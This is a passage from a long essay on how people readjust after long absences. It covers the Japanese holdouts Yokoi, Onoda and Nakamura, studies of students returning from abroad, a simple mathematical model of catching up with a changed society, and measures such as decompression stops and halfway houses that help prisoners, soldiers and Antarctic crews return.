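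### Yokoi's 25 years at home

The army called up Yokoi, a tailor, in 1941. When two local men found him on 24 January 1972, he was 56. His last two companions had died eight years earlier, and he had lived alone since then in a hole he had dug. Nine days after he was found, he landed in Tokyo and said he was ashamed to have come back alive.

In the first days after he was found, Shoichi Yokoi promised the governor of Guam that he would preach peace between Japan and the United States. He then told reporters in Tokyo that his experience might be useful because Japan might have to fight again. By June he remembered none of this. Hatashin, his nephew by marriage, thinks Yokoi was saying whatever he believed would keep him alive, so these statements are better evidence of his fear than of his values.

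Yokoi's parents were dead, and a gravestone in his home town dated his death to the summer of 1944. In hospital on Guam, he had heard the voices of dead comrades asking why he was going home alone. After he arrived in Japan, strangers wrote to call him a coward and a deserter. Some urged him to cut his stomach open, and somebody sent a razor. He said he first thought of suicide in the Tokyo hospital and had never considered it on Guam.

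One woman's family had refused to let her marry Yokoi because they doubted that he could adjust. In August 1972 he met Mihoko, who was 44 and had never married. He first asked whether she had come to gawp at him. She told him this was rude, and he replied that he liked people who were kind enough to scold him. They married on 3 November. Yokoi wrote and lectured about simple living, and his warnings about waste reached more people after the 1973 oil crisis.

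In July 1974 he ran as an independent for the Upper House of the Japanese parliament. He campaigned against money politics and inflation, called for respect for parents and teachers, and asked the government to stop destroying paddy fields. He spent 136,480 yen, about $440, and won 262,547 votes, finishing 73rd out of 112 candidates for 54 seats. Television programmes and conferences had dropped him when he announced his candidacy, and even an invitation to the emperor's tree-planting party was withdrawn. Mihoko later remembered the quiet that followed as their happiest time, and thought that a few more years of constant attention might have killed him.

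He then took up pottery and bought his first kiln in 1979. At an exhibition in a Tokyo department store in 1980, all his pieces sold in one day, and the invitations started again. In 1991 he attended the new emperor's garden party, to which he was invited for his work as a potter.

On his way home in 1972, Yokoi said he never wanted to see Guam again. But he went back more than ten times, partly for television companies, and wrote that he had enjoyed a freedom of mind there that he had lost in Japan. He screamed in his sleep until the last days of his life. In 1997 he stopped eating after Mihoko was badly hurt in a fall, and he died of a heart attack on 22 September, aged 82. By her account, shortly before his death he apologized to his dead friends for coming home without them.

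In the BBC's *Shoichi Yokoi, the Japanese soldier who held out in Guam* (2012), Hatashin says his uncle Yokoi never really settled back into life in modern Japan. Hatashin's book calls Yokoi's marriage to Mihoko "salvation for both" partners. Both judgements are plausible, since Yokoi could have been happy at home and still felt out of place in the country. But Hatashin was a proud relative who was six when the couple married, and much of what he knows about their private life comes from Mihoko.

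### Onoda leaves Japan again

Onoda came home on 12 March 1974, fitter than most men of his age and comfortable in front of cameras. At the airport, politicians eager to hand him their business cards pushed his elderly parents aside.

Onoda stayed in Japan for about a year. According to History Skills' *Hiroo Onoda*, he struggled for many months with how much the country had changed. In 1975 he moved to Brazil and ran a cattle ranch there for about a decade. Barnett says Onoda's brother already had a ranch and had offered him a place on it. Onoda later returned to Japan and founded a nature school, where he taught survival skills to young people. He kept lecturing until his death in January 2014, at 91.

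Hiroo Onoda's ranch in Brazil gave him outdoor work that suited his skills, with a relative nearby and no reporters at the gate, so leaving Japan was not necessarily a failure to readjust. His years on Lubang were his qualification for running the school, much as time in prison was for some released lifers who became counsellors. It probably helped that he chose when to return to Japan and had a plan, unlike in 1974.

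Onoda was evidently able to live and work in modern Japan without approving of it, and his values seem to have changed little. In a 1997 speech he said that his generation had dedicated their lives to the state and expected to be honoured after death at Yasukuni, the shrine to Japan's war dead. He complained that Japan had since "thrown away its pride as a nation".

### A home under another state

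Nakamura was an Amis, a member of one of Taiwan's indigenous peoples. He was born in 1923, when Taiwan was a Japanese colony, and the Japanese army sent him to the Indonesian island of Morotai in 1944. He hid there for 30 years, most of them alone in a clearing where he grew bananas and taro. He later hinted that he had left the other survivors because he feared they meant to murder him. On 18 December 1974, Indonesian soldiers walked into his clearing singing the Japanese national anthem to show they came as friends.

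Nakamura asked to go to Japan, where he had never been, but he had no right to live there. His homeland, Taiwan, had been under a Chinese Nationalist government for nearly 30 years, whereas Krikalev's country had broken up only months before he landed. Nakamura now had a Chinese name, Li Guang-Hui, besides his Japanese and Amis ones. When a journalist asked how he felt about wasting three decades, he answered angrily that he had been serving his country, by which he meant Japan.

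When Nakamura reached Taiwan in January 1975, he learned that his wife had remarried after the authorities declared him dead. She eventually came back to him. According to Mike Dash History, she left her second husband and started again with Nakamura in another town. Hatashin writes that the second husband, who had raised Nakamura's son, persuaded her to go.

Japan owed Nakamura very little back pay, and an embarrassed public collected a large sum for him, 4.25 million yen according to Mike Dash History and well over 10 million according to Hatashin. Hatashin says Nakamura gave the money to his son, who became the richest man among the local Amis, lost his friends and moved to Taipei. Nakamura became addicted to alcohol, tobacco and betel nuts, and died of lung cancer on 15 June 1979. Given his four and a half years of heavy drinking and smoking and his son's lost friendships, this was at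 best a poor recovery, though Mike Dash History calls it "a happy ending of a sort" because the couple were reconciled.

### What Japan made of them

In *Unexpected returns*, Trefalt (2001) studied how Japanese society reacted between 1950 and 1975 to such men, whom she calls stragglers. She found that as the war became more distant, people were more bewildered by these "living relics" and argued at length about what their return meant for the country.

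Reactions to the returning soldiers also changed. The press treated the first stragglers as curiosities, such as a group from New Guinea who said they had lived on mice and potatoes. Five men who came back in 1955 were briefly called "living spirits of the war dead". Trefalt argues, in a passage quoted by Mike Dash History, that people could forgive and commemorate soldiers who had died but found it much harder to know how to regard those who came back.

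Smithsonian magazine cites the journalist Nicholas Kristof, who wrote that older people often found Yokoi inspiring, while younger ones saw his long hiding as pointless. Onoda, an officer with a gleaming rifle, came much closer to the ideal of the loyal warrior, which made him more troubling. Most Japanese, in Trefalt's words, found him "only admirable in the most acutely uncomfortable way". He won many of them over by presenting himself as a self-reliant man who lived simply and by saying little about empire. Nakamura made it difficult to forget the empire, because his presence reminded Japan that it had sent colonial subjects to fight its war. The campaign on his behalf contributed to a 1987 law that paid two million yen to each surviving Taiwanese veteran.

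According to Asian Review of Books' *Homecomings*, the historian Yoshikuni Igarashi similarly argues that the media used returning soldiers to support a certain idea of post-war Japan, though the men's ties to the wartime past kept undermining it. Schutz thought that a family gradually comes to see an absent soldier as a type rather than a particular person, and the Japanese public saw these men that way without ever having met them. This made the men welcome, but it also made people lose patience when they didn't fit the type, as when Yokoi ran for office.

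Two other men came home to much less interest. Shigeyuki Hashimoto and Kiyoaki Tanaka had stayed in Malaya after the war and joined communist guerrillas, knowing that Japan had surrendered. Only a few reporters and family friends met them when they landed in January 1990. They had been away about 15 years longer than Yokoi, but they had fought for a cause that few people in Japan wanted to celebrate.

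### The people on the islands

Over three decades, Onoda's group killed about 30 people on Lubang and wounded about 100. They took cattle, rice, clothes and a radio from farmers, burned harvested rice every year, and sometimes captured and interrogated terrified villagers. In Inquirer's *Hiroo Onoda* (2014), a local guide says the men did not loot excessively. But the families of the dead remained angry about the killings.

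President Ferdinand Marcos pardoned Onoda in 1974 because his group had believed they were at war, according to Damn Interesting. The pardon spared Onoda a trial, but it couldn't settle anything between him and the bereaved families. He didn't return to Lubang until 1996, when he apologized and gave $10,000 for scholarships. The apology was worth making, but many of the people he owed it to must have died by then.

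Kozuka, one of Onoda's men, was killed 27 years after the war ended, believing he was still fighting it. His father confronted Onoda and held him responsible for the death. Onoda had led the group and, by his own account, helped persuade the others that the appeals to surrender were tricks.

Yokoi and Nakamura found it easier than Onoda to be on good terms with the people they had hidden from. Holdouts on Guam had killed a brother and a nephew of Jesus Duenas, one of the two men who found Yokoi, but Duenas's household gave Yokoi rice and fish the evening he was found. In 1986 the head of their village invited him back. On Morotai, villagers put up a statue of Nakamura, whom they called "the good Japanese" because he was said to have rescued a local girl from other soldiers in his unit.

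### How well did they readjust?

All the usual yardsticks except reoffending apply to these men.

| Returnee | Wellbeing | Relationships | Work | Shared values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ito and Minagawa (1960) | Ito slept badly at first; little is known about Minagawa | Ito was uneasy with women; the two still acted together in 1972 | Minagawa was said to be rich | Unknown |
| Yokoi (1972) | Mixed: some happy years, but lifelong nightmares | Good with his wife and friends; strangers harassed him | Good: author, lecturer and potter | Partial: he shared many older people's dislike of modern life |
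| Onoda (1974) | Poor at first, probably good later | Mixed: a brother in Brazil, but a bitter quarrel with Kozuka's father | Good: rancher, then head of a school | Weak: he still objected to post-war Japan in 1997 |
| Nakamura (1974) | Poor: addictions and an early death | Mixed: his wife came back, but his son became isolated | None recorded | Unknown |

Onoda objected most clearly to post-war values, yet he probably built the most stable later life. Nakamura, who isn't known to have objected to them, did worst. This suggests that having a place to go and something useful to do mattered more than accepting post-war values, though three or four cases are too few to establish this.

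Fame also makes these cases unusual. Members of the public paid for most of Yokoi's house, and Onoda's name must have helped his school. Some of Nakamura's Taiwanese comrades had left Morotai in 1956 and settled in Japan without such help. They had to pay their own hospital bills and spent the next decades doing badly paid work on road gangs. Their experience may be a better guide to how returnees fared without publicity.

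Other people also shaped the famous men's accounts of themselves. Yokoi rejected his publisher's first draft, saying nobody could have survived 28 years that way, and Mihoko wrote down a new version. Onoda's ghostwriter, Shin Ikeda, later wrote in his own book that he considered Onoda neither a hero nor a brave man.

The holdouts' wartime values may not have set them apart from other Japanese men of their age, many of whom had been through the same schools and the same army. Minoru Genda, who had been in Japan all along, stood for the governing party in the same election as Yokoi. He advertised his part in planning the attack on Pearl Harbor, wanted schools to teach the young a national spirit, and won a seat.

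## How long does it take to catch up with a society?

Yokoi lived in Japan for 25 years after he came back, and his nephew still doubted that he had ever settled. Most studies of returnees cover a much shorter time and assess each person only once or twice. Australian expeditioners answered questionnaires two and 12 months after their return, and people in the prison study gave one interview each, after between three and 42 months at home. Psychologists have followed readjustment more closely in sojourners, people who live in another country for a while, usually as students. Their absences are short and voluntary and they have plenty of company, so they are a poor comparison for a lifer or a holdout. But they are easier to study, because there are thousands of them and they leave and return on known dates.

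### The U-curve and the W-curve

The oldest theory about timing, the U-curve, is about moving abroad. Lysgaard, one of the psychologists who first described it, wrote in 1955 that newcomers to a country find adjustment easy at first, then go through a crisis in which they feel lonely and unhappy, and finally feel better as they become part of the community. According to The Foreign Service Journal (2009), a 1955 study of Norwegian Fulbright scholars also found, to the researchers' surprise, that the scholars had trouble readjusting to Norway.

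*An Extension of the U-Curve Hypothesis* (Gullahorn and Gullahorn, 1963) added a second U for the return, which turns the curve into a W. *Study Abroad Reentry* (Gray and Savicki, 2015) describes the return as a honeymoon at home, followed by a crisis, recovery and adjustment. Gullahorn and Gullahorn saw both halves of the W as adult socialization, in which people learn a society's habits and expectations, and what they learned earlier can help or get in the way. A student used to English manners, for example, has to relearn American ones while the English ones interfere.

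They thought the depth of the dip depends on how much the old or new ways matter to the person. If neither matters much, they wrote, the dip may be trivial but "probably exists". That makes the theory hard to refute, because anyone who finds no dip may have missed a trivial one.

The W-curve differs from a gradual recovery in predicting that returnees will feel fairly well just after landing, worse some weeks or months later, and then better again. Some people do have this delayed dip. Kumar became more detached from home in the weeks after he left Antarctica, and many astronauts feel low once their publicity tours end. To find out whether the dip is typical, researchers have to measure how returnees feel repeatedly, starting soon after arrival.

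Tests of this kind have given the U-curve little support. *The U-Curve on Trial* (Ward and colleagues, 1998) measured depression and difficulties in social situations among 35 Japanese students in New Zealand, within 24 hours of their arrival and again after 4, 6 and 12 months. Both were worst on the first day and decreased over time, so the study found no honeymoon. But the sample was small, and students who had just taken a long flight to a strange country may have been in an unusually bad mood. The study could also have missed a honeymoon in the second week and a crisis in the second month, because it took no measurements between the first day and month four.

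In *The Highs and Lows of a Cultural Transition*, Demes and Geeraert (2015) followed about 2,500 teenagers on exchange programmes in more than 50 countries and found five patterns in how their stress changed while they were abroad. In one, stress rose and then fell, as the U-curve predicts. In another, it started high and dropped, as it did for Ward's students. They called the other three mild stress, minor relief and resilience. The U-curve therefore seems to describe some people quite well, but not everybody.

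*Reentry adjustment of short-term student sojourners*, a dissertation, tested the second half of the W directly by comparing American students who had come back from abroad with 21 who had stayed in the United States and returned to college on the same schedule. Neither the group averages nor the individual students' scores followed a U. The students who had stayed reported more psychological symptoms than the travellers in weeks 3 and 9, and more depression in week 9. A researcher who had questioned only the travellers could have mistaken the ordinary strain of term for reverse culture shock. The comparison group was small, and students who choose to go abroad may be hardier to begin with, but few other studies of return have a comparison group.

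Gray and Savicki, who also reviewed this research, object to the timetable and to the suggestion that distress is inevitable, though they don't deny that some returning students are distressed. They also quote a review which found that people who write about or train sojourners still strongly support the W-curve, despite limited quantitative evidence for it. Its popularity is understandable, since a student who feels terrible in her second month at home may be comforted to hear that this is a normal stage, but students who feel fine shouldn't be told to expect a crisis.

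### The first six months at home

*Returning home* (Geeraert, Ward and Hanel, 2022) uses answers from 1,319 students who took part in the same project as Demes and Geeraert's. Their average age was 17, and they spent eight to ten months with a host family. About a month before going home, they predicted how well they would adapt. They reported how they were doing about two weeks and six months after their return. All the scales run from 1 to 7.

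| Measure | A month before return | 2 weeks after | 6 months after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ease of adapting to everyday life and social norms at home | 5.09 (predicted) | 5.14 | 5.51 |
| How good they felt about being home | 4.13 (predicted) | 4.20 | 4.30 |
| Stress | 2.68 | 2.83 | 2.90 |
| Satisfaction with life | 5.46 | 5.36 | 5.24 |

Everyday life became easier for the students by about a third of a standard deviation, a modest but clear improvement. Their feelings about being home improved much less, and their stress and satisfaction with life got slightly worse. They apparently became better at living at home without becoming happier there. The changes in stress and satisfaction might have had little to do with their return, since many 17-year-olds face exams and decisions about their future in those months. The analysis didn't compare the students with classmates who had never left.

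Černigoj, Jose and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Examination of Associations Among Coping Styles, Sociocultural Context, and Re-Entry Stress*, used data from the same project but added a measurement two months after return, when a crisis might be expected. Time since return explained only about 0.05% of the variation in each student's stress. This doesn't rule out a second dip, because the researchers tested for a straight-line trend, and stress that rose by month two and fell by month six could leave such a line almost flat. The students largely overlap with those in Geeraert and colleagues' analysis, so the two papers shouldn't count as independent evidence.

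Other studies found more distress. In *Sojourner readjustment*, Furukawa followed 199 Japanese adolescents who had spent a year with host families abroad. They still showed substantial emotional distress six months after returning. Japan may be a harder place to return to, since Černigoj and colleagues found somewhat more stress among students who went back to ethnically homogeneous countries, and Japan was the most homogeneous of the 45 in their data. But together, the three national characteristics they tested explained less than half a percent of the variation in stress, so the country a student returns to can't account for much of it.

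Adults may need longer than six months. In a study of American diplomats' spouses reported in the Foreign Service Journal, those who had been back for less than two years had more problems than those who had been back longer. The journal adds that earlier research usually found the most symptoms in the first six to 12 months. Černigoj and colleagues cite a study by Dykhouse and Bikos in which stress returned to its usual level within a year. These results suggest that most people who feel bad after returning from abroad recover within a year or two.

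Even this rough estimate has weaknesses. The spouses who had been home longer were different people from the recent arrivals, and some of those who disliked being home may have left on another posting. A normal stress level also doesn't show that someone has caught up, because a person can feel calm while knowing nothing of the last decade.

### Does a longer absence make return harder?

Studies of students provide little evidence about this because nearly all the students were away for a similar time. Gray and Savicki surveyed 81 American students, half of whom had been abroad for 16 weeks or less. Those who had stayed longer reported slightly fewer positive emotions after their return (a correlation of −0.22). Length of stay was not clearly linked to negative emotions or difficulty readapting. Staying away a few weeks longer might well have no visible effect, even if staying away 20 years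 longer had an enormous one.

How much the students had enjoyed themselves mattered more. Those who rated their time abroad more highly also found it harder to readapt (0.37). Gray and Savicki found that the half of the sample with the most difficulty struggled most with leaving friends in the host country, leaving its pace of life, and accepting that the experience was over. These students mostly missed what they had left behind. They had little to catch up with at home, since a country hardly changes in 16 weeks.

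Having lived abroad before didn't seem to help either. In the dissertation with the comparison group, students who had done so had more difficulty on their return. Perhaps each stay had made them more attached to life abroad, or perhaps people who feel out of place at home are more likely to keep leaving.

Studies of sojourners can tell us only a limited amount about lifers and holdouts. A student's difficulties after a semester in Spain and Onoda's after 29 years on Lubang may both look like reverse culture shock, but the student has changed more than her country has, while Japan had probably changed more than Onoda. There is therefore no good reason to estimate readjustment time after a much longer absence by scaling up the months a student needs.

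### How quickly do adults take on new values?

Some returning students report friction over values. The half of Gray and Savicki's sample that struggled most rated the difficulty of accepting American values at 3.8 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 3.4 for re-establishing relationships with friends and family. *Reentry Issues Upon Returning From Study Abroad Programs* (2010), a survey of 669 American college students, found that those who had studied abroad were more sceptical of their own country's culture than those who hadn't. Neither study measured the students' views before they left, so some may have been keener to go abroad because they already doubted their country's values. The studies also don't show how long the friction lasted.

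Migrants are a better comparison for someone who has missed decades. Adults who move to a new country bring the values of one society and have to live among people with different ones, much as a holdout did when he returned to post-war Japan. Migrants can also fill in a values questionnaire before they leave and every year afterwards. If their answers moved steadily towards those of their new neighbours, the yearly rate would be a reasonable first guess at how fast a returnee catches up.

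Russo and colleagues give no such rate in their review, but they explain why values tend to change slowly. People are usually satisfied with their values and see no reason to change them. They also vividly remember events that fit their values and reinterpret events that don't, much as Onoda reinterpreted the news of Japan's wealth.

According to the same review, changes in a person's values are more likely to last when those values are challenged gradually and repeatedly. Someone just released after 30 years faces decades of social change all at once, which may be the least persuasive way to encounter it. The gradual, repeated challenges begin afterwards, in everyday events such as shopping or arguing with a grandchild.

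Age at arrival probably matters a great deal. Values change most in adolescence, so a migrant who arrives at 14 should take on the new country's values faster than one who arrives at 40. This is an inference from how values develop in general, and it is hard to test on migrants because, of two 40-year-old migrants, the one who arrived as a child has also lived in the country much longer. To separate the two effects, researchers would have to compare people who have spent the same number of years in a country but arrived at different ages. They would also need to test people in both countries, because people in the country the migrants left may have been changing in the same direction.

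If the same holds for returnees, most holdouts and lifers came home too old to change their values quickly. Someone who went to prison at 15 also lived among other prisoners during the years when his values were easiest to change.

### A simple model of catching up

A small piece of mathematics helps to show what "catching up" involves. Let G be the gap between a returnee and his home society, measured in years of social change. A man with a gap of 29 is as far behind as if he had just stepped out of the society of 29 years ago. Let h be the rate at which home keeps changing. At its usual pace, h is 1, meaning one year of change per calendar year. Let T be the catch-up time, which describes how slowly the returnee learns. The gap then changes at this rate:

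dG/dt = h − G/T

The left side is the change in the gap per year. The gap grows by h as the home society changes and shrinks by G/T as the returnee catches up. He therefore catches up fastest at the start, when he has the most to learn, and slows down as the gap shrinks. With a gap of 29 years and a T of 2, he begins by covering 14.5 years of social change per calendar year, while the home society changes by only one year's worth. With a T of 10, he begins by covering 2.9 years of change per calendar year.

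The solution to the equation, where G₀ is the gap on the day of return and t the number of years since then, is:

G = hT + (G₀ − hT) × e^(−t/T)

This table gives the gap for someone who starts 29 years behind, about the length of Onoda's absence, with h at 1.

| Years since return | Gap if T = 2 | Gap if T = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 29 |
| 1 | 18.4 | 27.2 |
| 2 | 11.9 | 25.6 |
| 5 | 4.2 | 21.5 |
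| 10 | 2.2 | 17.0 |
| 25 | 2.0 | 11.6 |

These numbers are illustrative and not fitted to any data, but they show how much the outcome depends on T. After five years, the fast learner has nearly caught up, while the slow one is still more than 21 years behind.

In this model, the gap never closes completely. It settles at hT, where the returnee learns as fast as home changes, so the fast learner stays two years behind and the slow one ends up ten years behind. This isn't necessarily a failure, because people who never left also take time to adopt changes. A neighbour with a T of 10 would be ten years behind too. It makes more sense to measure how much further behind the returnee is than people like him, and this extra gap halves every 0.7 × T years. With a T of 10, he would need about 29 years to get within one year of such a neighbour, as long as he was away.

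In the model, someone can also fall further behind after he comes home. If T is 40, a man who starts 29 years behind learns less than a year's worth of change each year, so his gap slowly grows. This could happen to a released prisoner who lives alone, avoids anything new and talks mainly to men he knew inside.

The model predicts almost no difficulty readjusting for a student who spends 16 weeks in Spain, because her absence adds less than four months to whatever gap she already had. If she is miserable when she gets back, the cause must be something the model leaves out, such as missing her friends there.

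### Why one catch-up time isn't enough

Returnees learn some things faster than others, so a single catch-up time T would be misleading. Ward and colleagues' study of students in New Zealand gives a small example. On arrival, the students' depression scores and social difficulties were almost uncorrelated (−0.05), but after a year, those with more social difficulties also tended to be more depressed (0.36). If two such basic measures of adjustment can be unrelated, skills, relationships and values probably can be too.

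Skills fit the model best. A man who left before the mobile phone can learn to use a smartphone without first mastering pagers and flip phones, so he can cover many years of change in a few weeks. The closest thing to a measurement of T for skills is Geeraert and colleagues' scale of how easy students found everyday life at home, though it also covers social norms. The average rose from 5.14 two weeks after they returned to 5.51 at six months.

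To calculate T from those two numbers, we would need to know where the scores would have levelled off. If they would have levelled off at 5.6, the students had closed most of the gap by month six, and T was about three months. If they would have kept rising to the top of the scale, T was about two years. We can't tell which, because the researchers didn't ask the students before they left how easy they found life at home. Doing so, or asking the students a few more times after month six, would have mostly settled the question.

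Relationships fit the model less well because they can't be measured in "years of social change." A father who has been away for 20 years has to get to know his daughter, which depends on her as well as on him. If one of his parents has died, no amount of effort can restore that relationship.

The evidence on how relationships change with time is thin. *Eliciting Challenges on Social Connectedness among Filipino Nurse Returnees* (Cortez, Del Rosario and Diño, 2016) surveyed 107 nurses who had worked abroad and come back for good. Those who had been home longer felt somewhat more connected to other people, but the correlation was only 0.22, so time since return accounted for about 5% of the differences in how connected they felt. Even that could be an overestimate, because nurses who felt disconnected may have gone abroad again before the survey. On average the nurses felt fairly well connected,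 scoring 4.75 on a scale from 1 to 6, though they agreed a little less with the statements about belonging to a community.

Twelve of the nurses also gave interviews. They had worked abroad for almost 12 years on average, which is much closer in length to a long prison sentence than a semester abroad is, and had been home for four to 15 years. But the researchers measured each nurse's connectedness only once, so the survey can't show how long it takes to catch up on relationships.

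Values are the hardest case for the model, which assumes that the returnee always moves towards home and that home never moves towards him. Onoda was still complaining about post-war Japan 23 years after his return. His T for values could have been very long, or he could have decided that he was right and the country was wrong. Home can also move towards the returnee, as when the oil crisis made the Japanese more interested in Yokoi's advice about waste. None of the studies of sojourners tracked people's values for years after their return, so any T for values is a guess. It is probably much longer than the T for skills, since adults' values are fairly stable.

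If so, the difference will mislead people. Suppose a man comes home 29 years behind, with a T of 1 for skills and 10 for values. After five years his skills are only about 1.2 years out of date, but his values are still 21.5 years behind. He pays by phone and sends his grandchildren photographs, so they assume he has caught up. When he then says something about marriage or obedience that was ordinary when he left, they are likely to think he is being unkind, though they would have made allowances in his first week home.

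## What makes a return more likely to succeed?

Teaching people to use smartphones addresses the easiest part of a return, because people probably regain skills faster than relationships or values. Antarctic programmes, armed forces and some prison services try to do more by keeping people in touch with home, preparing them for what they will find, slowing down the journey back and advising their families. Most of these measures are sensible, but finding out whether they work is much harder.

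### Staying in touch

Contact during the absence should keep the gap smaller. In the simple model of catching up, a prisoner who hears about changes at home begins to catch up before his release. If letters and visits let him learn half as fast as he would outside (a T of 20 instead of 10), then after 29 years he would be about 15 years behind instead of 29. Contact should also protect relationships, since a family that talks to an absent man every week is less likely to think of him as a type, as Schutz described.

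Australian winterers can now phone, message and video-call home. InPsych's *Life in the Australian Antarctic Program* (2021), an article written from inside the programme, calls this contact a "double-edged sword". People who have kept up with events at home may find the return easier. But during the winter, photographs of a birthday party can make them feel more isolated, and news of a family problem can make them feel helpless because they can't go home. Contact also does little for someone who distrusts what they are told, as Onoda distrusted the true information that reached him.

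Prisoners vary much more than winterers in how much contact they have with people outside, so they should be the better group for studying whether contact helps. The Sentencing Project reports that people outside prison gave its 33 participants food, clothes and money after release, and helped them find homes and jobs. It therefore wants prisons to allow more contact with families and community groups. But people who have a lot of contact usually have other advantages too, so it is hard to tell how much the contact itself helps.

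### Why people with more support do better anyway

The selection problem affects nearly all the evidence on what helps returnees. For example, a man with a close family gets more visits in prison, and after his release the same family may give him a bed and find him a job. He will probably do better than a man without visitors, even if the visits themselves made no difference.

An invented example shows how misleading it can be. Two hundred people leave prison, half of them with close families. Visits have no effect on how they do, but 70% of those with close families do well, compared with 40% of the others.

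| | Had regular visits | Had few or no visits |
|---|---|---|
| Close family | 56 of 80 do well | 14 of 20 do well |
| No close family | 8 of 20 do well | 32 of 80 do well |
| Everyone | 64 of 100 do well | 46 of 100 do well |

The upper rows compare people with similar families and show no difference linked to visits. A researcher who saw only the bottom row would wrongly credit visits with an improvement of 18 percentage points. In practice, researchers can't measure family closeness very well, and the number of visits is one of the measures they would use.

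A lottery would solve most of this problem. If a prison can pay the travel costs of only half the families who ask, it can draw names at random and compare how the prisoners in the two groups do after release. Strong and weak families would then be about equally common in both groups.

Selection can also hide a real benefit. A psychologist who has time to call only ten returning expeditioners will call the ten she is most worried about, and they may do worse than the rest even if the calls help them.

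It is also hard to tell how much support helps Antarctic crews readjust, because they have passed a demanding selection before they receive any. InPsych reports that a stable home and family support help people adapt to the station. If people with these advantages are more likely to apply and be selected, many of them would probably have readjusted well without a debriefing or a booklet.

### Preparing for home before getting there

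Preparation can teach missing skills, and it can also correct expectations, which should help if Schutz was right about why homecomers struggle. The Australian programme tried this in 2020 with crews who had left before the pandemic and were about to return. According to InPsych, it explained what people at home had had to cope with that year, and advised the crews to take their time and follow the lead of family and friends. The crews knew the facts from the news but had never had to keep their distance from anyone, and some joked that strangers would shout at them for standing too close.

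The article doesn't report how they fared. Even correct expectations may not be enough. The exchange students who predicted fairly accurately how easily they would adapt still became slightly less satisfied with life over the next six months.

Organizations often spend more effort on preparing people to leave than on helping them return. Rachael Robertson, who spent nine months in Antarctica with 17 other people, writes that she trained well for the ice but was not ready to come home, where the noise and smells seemed very strong. Some of the people Van Puyvelde and colleagues interviewed complained that their organizations screened them thoroughly before departure, but hardly or not at all during the stay or afterwards.

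American prisons offer little release planning, and long-term prisoners can find it especially hard to get into classes. A counsellor told one Oregon participant in The Sentencing Project's study that they had "too much time" left for any programme. This makes some sense for a course in office software, which would be out of date by release, but much less for basic schooling. A prisoner who is always behind people with shorter sentences may never get a place.

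The Sentencing Project recommends special programmes for people who have served ten years or more. These would include technology lessons, frank discussion of how society has changed, and practice in dealing with people. It also wants prisons to have their own reentry staff, as in Virginia and Missouri. Its participants' wishes are a good guide to what such a programme should teach but weaker evidence that it would work, since almost anyone who has had a hard time will wish they had been better prepared.

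### A slow voyage or a quick flight

The polar crew members in Van Puyvelde and colleagues' study often preferred to go home by ship, which gave them time to readapt instead of going from the ice into crowds overnight. Between Hobart and Casey, an Australian Antarctic station, a ship takes seven to ten days and a plane about four and a half hours, according to the Australian Antarctic Program's *Expeditioner Handbook* (2026).

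There is some evidence that they were right. When Australia began flying people to and from Antarctica as well as sending them by ship, Norris, Ayton and Paton (2017), in *Comparing ship versus plane-based personnel movement of Australian Antarctic expeditioners*, studied 88 expeditioners who had travelled in different ways. Two months after their return, those who had flown home reported significantly more distress than those who had sailed, but at 12 months the difference was no longer significant. How people had travelled to Antarctica made no significant difference to their wellbeing.

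The expeditioners who flew home may have had different jobs or shorter stays than those who sailed, because the route depends partly on the station and the season and was not randomly assigned. The ship passengers had also been away from the station for at least a week longer when they answered the two-month questionnaire. If distress fades after people leave the ice, theirs had more time to fade. That would still be a benefit of sailing, but a week in a quiet hotel might help just as much. A voyage also has the drawback of keeping people away from their families for longer.

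Some armed forces give soldiers a short stop on the way home, called decompression. After a tour in Afghanistan in 2002, Canadian soldiers spent three to five days in Guam, where they rested and attended sessions on family life, work, anger and suicide. According to a report published by the Government of Canada, they then worked up to five full days and seven half days at home before going on leave. The report's author at first had reservations about stopping at a separate location, but concluded that his reservations were unnecessary. He judged that the stop had gone well, but we can't tell from that whether the soldiers were better off a year later.

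Anyone who has been on contract with the Australian Antarctic Program for more than six weeks goes through a debrief period in Kingston, near Hobart. Its length can depend on how long they were away and how they travelled. The program describes the debrief as part of a "staged transition" to home. Psychologists ask expeditioners about their experience, look for signs of trouble and explain what the next weeks may be like. New Zealand's navy starts this support before the ship gets home. According to the New Zealand Defence Force's *Opening up when it's time to come home* (2024), psychologists joined a ship on its last leg from Sydney to Auckland and talked to each member of the crew.

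The Australian programme also publishes a guide for expeditioners and their families, quoted in Australian Antarctic Program's *Fresh berries and a dog to pat*. The guide advises those who fly home to keep their first couple of days there fairly free, because they will be more tired than they expect. Smells, crowds and even the speed of a car can feel overwhelming. Ben Patrick, who was about to fly home after a year as station leader at Casey, said he and his crew didn't know how they would react to civilization after such a short flight.

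### Leaving prison in stages

Prisons can make a return gradual in several ways. Temporary release lets a prisoner go out for a day or a few days to work or see family. In an open prison, which has little security, some prisoners have jobs outside. A halfway house is a supervised hostel where people live towards the end of a sentence or just after it.

Temporary leave and halfway houses let people meet the outside world while they still have a bed and someone to ask for help. Prisoners on leave may find that they panic in crowds, and can then practise coping before their final release. A place in a halfway house would have meant that Evan Smith, a wheelchair user whom prison staff left on a New York street, did not have to depend on an office that had already closed.

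Reoffending figures for temporary release, open prisons and halfway houses are easy to misread. Prisons choose people for the first two partly because they seem unlikely to reoffend, so low reoffending afterwards may only show that staff chose well. An open prison may also send people who break its rules back to a closed one. If researchers count only those who stayed to the end, the open prison will look better than it is. Halfway houses can look worse than they are, because staff who watch residents closely notice more broken rules and may send more residents back to prison.

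A fair evaluation would therefore compare similar prisoners, count everyone who started the scheme, and report new crimes separately from broken rules. Interviews such as those by The Sentencing Project can't replace this comparison. The study of ships and planes can't either, because a winterer may need ten days to get used to traffic, while a prisoner has to find a home and a job.

### People who have done it before, and something to do

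Someone who has already made the same return can explain life both in isolation and after it. A former prisoner knows that a newly released man is waiting for permission to open a door, and also knows how to fill in an online form. The former prisoner may be easier to ask than a daughter or a parole officer, and his own life is evidence that a person can readjust.

In The Sentencing Project's study, volunteering and groups run by prisoners helped people build skills for everyday life and change how they saw themselves. This is a reason to let former prisoners mentor others where parole rules allow it. But most participants had chosen to join these groups, and those who joined may have been the most determined to change. A mentor who is struggling could also do harm.

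Polar crews often provide this company informally. Members of four crews in Van Puyvelde and colleagues' study were still in regular contact, and another crew met every year. The Australian programme has a mentoring scheme for expeditioners. Yokoi was relieved when Ito and Minagawa, who had hidden on the same island, came to see him in his first days back, but the visit's effect on his next 25 years is unknown.

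A useful role at home should help a returnee because it brings in money and gives his day a purpose. It also puts him in regular contact with people who don't share his past, so he meets new habits and values gradually. Onoda and many of the released lifers who stayed out of prison had work in which their past was an advantage.

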